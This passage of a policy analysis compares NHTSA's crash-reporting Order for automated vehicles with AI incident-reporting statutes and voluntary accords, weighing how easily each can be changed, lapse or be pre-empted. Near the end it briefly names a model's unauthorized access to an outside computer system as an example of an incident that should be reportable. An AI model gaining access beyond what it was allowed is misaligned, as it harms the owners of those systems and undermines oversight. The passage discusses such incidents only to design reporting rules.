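NHTSA relied much more on its power to ask questions. By asking, it learned that Tesla's update might have helped in only three of nine crashes, and that other crashes might be missing because of gaps in the company's data. California could give its emergency office the same power to ask about incident reports and leave penalties to the attorney general. Engineers who want to report a near miss in confidence would still need another place to send it, preferably one that never learns which company they work for.

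## How easily each rule can be changed or withdrawn

NHTSA could end the Order without a vote in Congress or a public consultation. Its chief counsel issued the current version in April 2025, and a later chief counsel could replace or cancel it in the same way. This freedom let the agency start collecting reports quickly in 2021, but it also means the program depends on each new administration's support. The American AI laws are statutes, which are harder to repeal, but they can still change quickly. New York rewrote its law nine months before its effective date.

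### The power behind the Order

The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, as amended, allows NHTSA to "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports". NHTSA relied on those words in 2021 to order companies to report crashes. To write a regulation instead, it would have had to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them before anyone had to report a crash. It only had to serve the order on each company, and the duty covered any crash the company learned of ten or more days after being served.

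The Act permits NHTSA to demand crash reports but doesn't require it to. If the agency withdrew the Order, an older early-warning regulation would still apply, but it would be a poor substitute. Companies report under that regulation only quarterly, and their reports don't identify cars with ADS or Level 2 systems, according to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026). A manufacturer can leave out a death unless someone has made a claim or alleged a defect. A robotaxi operator doesn't have to report at all unless it also counts as a manufacturer.

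No federal agency has a comparable power over the safety of frontier AI. In October 2023, President Joe Biden tried to fill part of that gap with an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. The crash reporting order survived the same change of government, but such measures last only if someone in the new administration wants to keep them.

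### How the Order survived

NHTSA set the first version to expire after three years. The first amendment, which moved reporting to an online portal, kept the same end date, according to Inside Global Tech. The second and third amendments each restarted the three-year period.

| Version | Issued | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Original | June 29, 2021 | June 29, 2024 |
| First amendment | August 5, 2021 | June 29, 2024 |
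| Second amendment | April 5, 2023 | April 5, 2026 |
| Third amendment | April 24, 2025 | April 24, 2028 |

The Order is next due to expire nine months before the current presidential term ends, so the administration could end the reports by letting it expire.

In December 2024, Reuters reported that Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping the Order's crash-reporting requirement, which the team regarded as excessive data collection. Tesla, which files far more reports than any other company, disliked the Order, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump. Reuters could not establish whether Musk had influenced the recommendation. Other car makers had also been asking for lighter reporting duties since 2021, mainly later deadlines and fewer reports.

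In April 2025, NHTSA kept the Order but gave companies more time to report crashes and required them to report fewer. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, calls the changes modest. When the agency consulted on the program in 2026, it received 14 comments, four of them from one person. Most supported continuing the program for another three years but also asked for changes. Consumer Reports called mandatory incident reporting "essential" to NHTSA's safety work.

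NHTSA's reply to those comments suggests one reason the Order survived. The administration wants to replace what it calls an onerous patchwork of state rules on automated vehicles, and NHTSA argues that consistent federal reporting makes companies less likely to face many different state reporting formats. The administration has a stronger case against state rules if the federal government collects the reports itself. The same argument could appeal to AI developers that would rather report to one federal office than to several states.

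Changing the Order doesn't cancel duties that companies already had. Under the 2025 text, NHTSA can still enforce all the earlier versions, so the amendment did not excuse Tesla's late reports from 2023 or 2024. An AI law should include a similar provision. Otherwise, a developer that had failed to report an incident might escape a penalty when the legislature changed the definition of an incident.

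### The lapse in paperwork approval

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions. OMB gives each approved set of questions a control number, and nobody has to answer a set that lacks a valid number.

NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), an emergency request filed on June 29, asked OMB to decide by the next business day because recent crashes had killed and seriously injured people. OMB approved the request on June 30, before any company had a report due. Emergency approval lasts at most six months, so NHTSA applied that December for a three-year approval.

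OMB granted a three-year approval on March 6, 2023. NHTSA didn't begin the public part of the renewal process until March 4, 2026, two days before the third anniversary. In that day's notice, NHTSA described the reporting program as "currently approved". But the law requires 60 days for public comment before an agency can submit its request to OMB, so NHTSA couldn't have submitted the request before the approval ran out. In a second notice on May 26, NHTSA asked for a "reinstatement of a previously approved information collection".

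Reinstatement is the usual term when an approval has expired. NHTSA's supporting statement for the same request still refers in places to a "currently approved" collection, and OMB might have granted a short extension that doesn't appear in these documents. Still, the dates and the change of wording make it very likely that the approval lapsed in the spring of 2026.

While approval is lapsed, the Order continues to exist, but NHTSA has trouble enforcing it. The Paperwork Reduction Act protects people from penalties for ignoring an unapproved request, and they can raise that defense at any point, including in court. Courts have rejected the defense when a statute itself requires the information, as with tax returns. That exception probably wouldn't help NHTSA, because the 1966 Act lets the agency decide whether to ask for crash reports.

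Suppose a car maker received notice of a fatal crash on April 10, 2026, and never reported it. If the approval had lapsed by then, the company would have a good defense against a fine, but it would have no such defense for missing a report due in February. The paperwork law exempts investigations of particular companies, so NHTSA could still have sent the car maker questions about the April crash if it had heard of it some other way.

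Companies seem to have kept reporting. NHTSA published data through May 15, and Tesla later reported its record number of crashes for July. Stopping would have saved a company about two hours per report, but it would also have given NHTSA a reason to look at the company more closely.

It is unclear what OMB decided. By law, it has 60 days to answer. If it doesn't, the agency may treat the silence as approval and collect the information for up to a year. There is no sign that OMB refused, and unless it did, NHTSA should have had a valid approval again by late summer.

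The paperwork law also makes the Order easier to narrow than to widen. The 2025 amendment took effect that June, almost nine months before NHTSA published its notice about renewing approval for the modified program. Few companies would object to reporting less, but if NHTSA had instead started asking for mileage, a company could have argued that OMB hadn't approved the question. A federal order on AI incidents would face the same problem if the agency learned from a new kind of failure that it had been asking the wrong questions.

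### The planned regulation

NHTSA plans to turn the Order into a regulation. *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, an alert the law firm Honigman wrote while the second version of the Order was in force, says the agency intended to publish a proposal that November. NHTSA was considering covering a wider range of incidents and requiring reports of fleet sizes and miles traveled. The regulation could therefore require the exposure data that NHTSA has refused to add to the Order.

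NHTSA did not publish a proposal in November. The rule was still on the department's list of planned proposals in July 2026, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and NHTSA does not appear to have published it since. The agency has other priorities. At least 15 items on the list concern automated vehicles, and many of them would change old standards that assume a human driver, such as requirements for sun visors.

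A presidential order from January 2025 adds an obstacle by requiring agencies to identify at least ten regulations to repeal for each new one and to offset any new costs. NHTSA probably has enough old rules to offer, since it published 14 deregulatory rules in one day in June 2026. It could also argue that codifying its crash-reporting Order would add little cost because companies already file the reports, though that argument would be weaker if the new rule also required them to report mileage.

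A final regulation would be harder to remove than the Order. NHTSA would have to propose the repeal, consider comments and give reasons that could hold up in court. It lost such a case in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled that it hadn't adequately explained its decision to drop a requirement for air bags or automatic seat belts. The process also takes time. Even the 14 rules NHTSA issued in June 2026 to remove obsolete text came about a year after it proposed them.

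But an agency can delay a regulation quickly. In early 2025, NHTSA finalized a rule on seat belt warnings, with deadlines in 2026 for front seats and 2027 for rear seats. Car makers asked for more time, and in April 2026 the agency moved both deadlines to September 2028 through an interim rule that took effect immediately. A future administration could similarly postpone new reporting duties without repealing them.

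An unfinished rule isn't protected from a change of administration. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program for overseeing automated vehicles, and NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. If NHTSA drafts a good crash reporting rule but doesn't finish it, the agency's later leaders can withdraw it too.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could require crash reporting by statute, and at least two bills would do so. U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in February, would set federal rules for vehicles with ADS. It would replace the Order with a national data repository, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes an earlier draft. Manufacturers would have to report serious crashes and, for at least five years, the miles their systems drove each quarter.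 State and local transportation agencies could use the repository but couldn't require companies to report the same crashes to them.

The mileage requirement would clearly improve on the Order, but other parts of the bill are weaker. As Sidley describes it, the repository would cover only crashes in which an ADS was engaged. If the repository replaced the whole Order, NHTSA would stop receiving reports on Level 2 cars, including the kind that led it to investigate Tesla's cameras.

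Brooks (2026) told a House committee in January that the draft required less crash reporting on Level 3 and higher systems than NHTSA already required, would have let manufacturers hide the details of crashes, and left out incidents that didn't end in a crash. The introduced bill then extended the draft's deadlines from 20 days after a crash or 7 days after notice to 30 or 10, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs*. Under the Order, companies have five days from notice.

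A rival bill, the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Data Act* from Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, would keep more of the existing system by writing NHTSA's current crash reporting into law. It would also add reporting on mileage, unplanned stops and the blocking of emergency vehicles. These additions would fill two of the main gaps in the Order.

A third bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require operators of automated commercial vehicles to report incidents to the federal trucking regulator. A House committee approved it in May with support from both parties. The bill would not change NHTSA's Order.

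None of these bills appears to have become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced. The House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate didn't. If NHTSA had waited for Congress, it might still have no crash reports of this kind.

### Four instruments compared

The table compares the Order with three other ways of requiring or encouraging reports.

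| Instrument | Speed of adoption | Steps to repeal | Exposure to litigation | Ability to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency order, such as NHTSA's | Days, if a statute already gives the power | A new order, or waiting for it to expire | Moderate: a company could argue that the agency should have written a regulation | High, though new questions need OMB approval |
| Regulation, such as NHTSA's planned rule | Usually a year or more | Proposal, comments and a reasoned decision | High: opponents can challenge both adoption and repeal | Low to moderate: most changes repeat the process |
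| Statute, such as SB 53, RAISE, SB 315 or the EU AI Act | Months to many years | A new law | Moderate: courts can strike it down, and federal law can displace a state act | Low, unless it lets an agency change the details |
| Voluntary commitment, such as the White House accord | Days to months | A company leaves, or officials lose interest | Low: there is little to enforce | High, if the participants agree |

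The accord, which Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, is the newest of the AI measures. On December 3, the White House said six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. The auditors might find incidents that a developer would rather not report. But the deadlines announced that day don't include one for reporting incidents to the government, and a company could abandon its commitments without breaking the law.

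NHTSA's experience with AV STEP is a reason to be cautious about voluntary programs. The agency withdrew the proposal partly because industry comments suggested that few companies would join, while safety groups thought a voluntary program wouldn't cover enough. AI developers have been more willing to join voluntary programs, perhaps because they find it awkward to refuse a president who can influence their contracts and export licenses. That pressure may disappear when the president's priorities change.

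The EU Code of Practice is also voluntary, but a developer that leaves it still has to report serious incidents under Article 55 of the AI Act. It would also lose an easy way to show that it complies and have to find another. This makes the Code much more durable than the accord. Officials can also revise the Code's details without amending the Act.

### Whether statutes are safer

Statutes give the best protection against an agency that has lost interest. California's emergency office can't cancel SB 53, and a new governor would need the legislature's help to repeal it. But a statute protects only what its text requires, and companies have their best chance to weaken a bill before it passes. SB 53 followed the veto of SB 1047, which its author considers the broader bill.

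New York narrowed its law after the governor signed it. A March 2026 amendment replaced the original triggers before any developer had to comply with them, so the state never found out how they would have worked.

Legislatures can also delay a law. Under the EU's AI Act, most duties on high-risk systems were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards weren't ready. The duties would start by December 2027 for uses such as hiring and by August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In 2026, the European Parliament and member states agreed to a delay. Article 73's reporting duty has little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. The delay didn't cover the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

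A statute that stays in force can become outdated. NHTSA amended the Order three times in less than four years, twice after reviewing reports and finding that some weren't worth the effort. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident hasn't changed since the law passed, although the Hugging Face case exposed a gap within seven months of the law taking effect. The computing threshold will also become outdated. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing, those models could take fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to build, and the law wouldn't cover them.

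A statute is therefore better if the main danger is that a later government will abandon reporting, while an order is better if the main danger is that the first set of triggers will miss important events, provided the agency wants to fix the triggers. A statute can also make reporting worse. The SELF DRIVE Act, for example, could lock in weaker reporting than an existing order provides.

### Federal pre-emption

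State AI laws have an extra weakness because Congress can pre-empt them. In 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

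An executive order can't displace a state law on its own. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. So far, nothing has displaced the state incident laws, and developers still have to prepare for the New York and Illinois laws to take effect in January.

The effect of pre-emption depends on what replaces the state laws. The 2025 ban would have removed state duties without creating a federal one. The SELF DRIVE Act would stop states from collecting certain crash reports but give their transportation agencies access to the federal ones. That might be a fair exchange for a state official who wants to know about crashes if the federal data were complete, but a bad one if companies could redact the data freely.

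The Order doesn't stop states from requiring more reporting. NHTSA acknowledges that some states have duplicate or additional requirements, and it encourages them to match its own. The state rules create extra paperwork for companies, but they also give the public a second source, such as California's mileage records, when the federal data are incomplete.

SB 53 already lets the emergency office recognize federal incident reporting requirements that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a developer can then choose to follow those instead. Congress could use the same test in a pre-emption law, so that state duties would end only after an equivalent federal system had started. That would prevent a gap in which developers reported to nobody while a federal agency spent years writing its rules.

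### A fixed duty with adjustable triggers

A statute could require developers to report incidents and let an agency update the list of reportable events. The 1966 Act gives NHTSA great freedom over what to ask but doesn't require it to ask anything. SB 53 requires developers to report and lets no agency drop that requirement, but it also lets no agency add events to the list. The EU comes closer to combining a fixed duty with adjustable details. Its Act sets the duty to report, the Commission can change the computing threshold without new legislation, and the Code specifies the deadlines.

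The list should have some permanent entries, so that reporting starts even if the agency never writes a rule. The SELF DRIVE Act does this for cars by listing outcomes such as a death or an air bag deployment in the bill itself. For AI, the permanent entries could include a death linked to a model and a model's unauthorized access to an outside computer system. NHTSA's planned regulation is more than a year late, and a new AI office might be slower.

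Adding a reporting trigger should be easier than removing one. An agency could add a trigger immediately for six months, the period OMB allowed NHTSA in 2021, and consult the public before making it permanent. To remove a trigger, it would first have to consult the public and explain what the reports had shown. Under this rule, California's emergency office could have required reports of similar break-ins within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. Instead, OpenAI had to ask for a new law at the end of a legislative session.

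Developers could reasonably object that an overcautious agency might keep adding triggers until companies had to report every software bug. The statute could limit new triggers to events that a company can recognize without judging intent or catastrophic risk. It could also require the agency to estimate the work involved and to remove triggers that had produced nothing useful after two or three years. NHTSA did something similar when it decided that minor collisions weren't worth its staff's time.

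It is harder to stop a hostile agency from leaving the reporting triggers unchanged but not enforcing them. The agency could stop reading the reports, or never penalize a company for failing to file one. A statute can reduce that risk by sending reports to two bodies, as Illinois does with its attorney general and emergency agency, so that one can act if the other doesn't.
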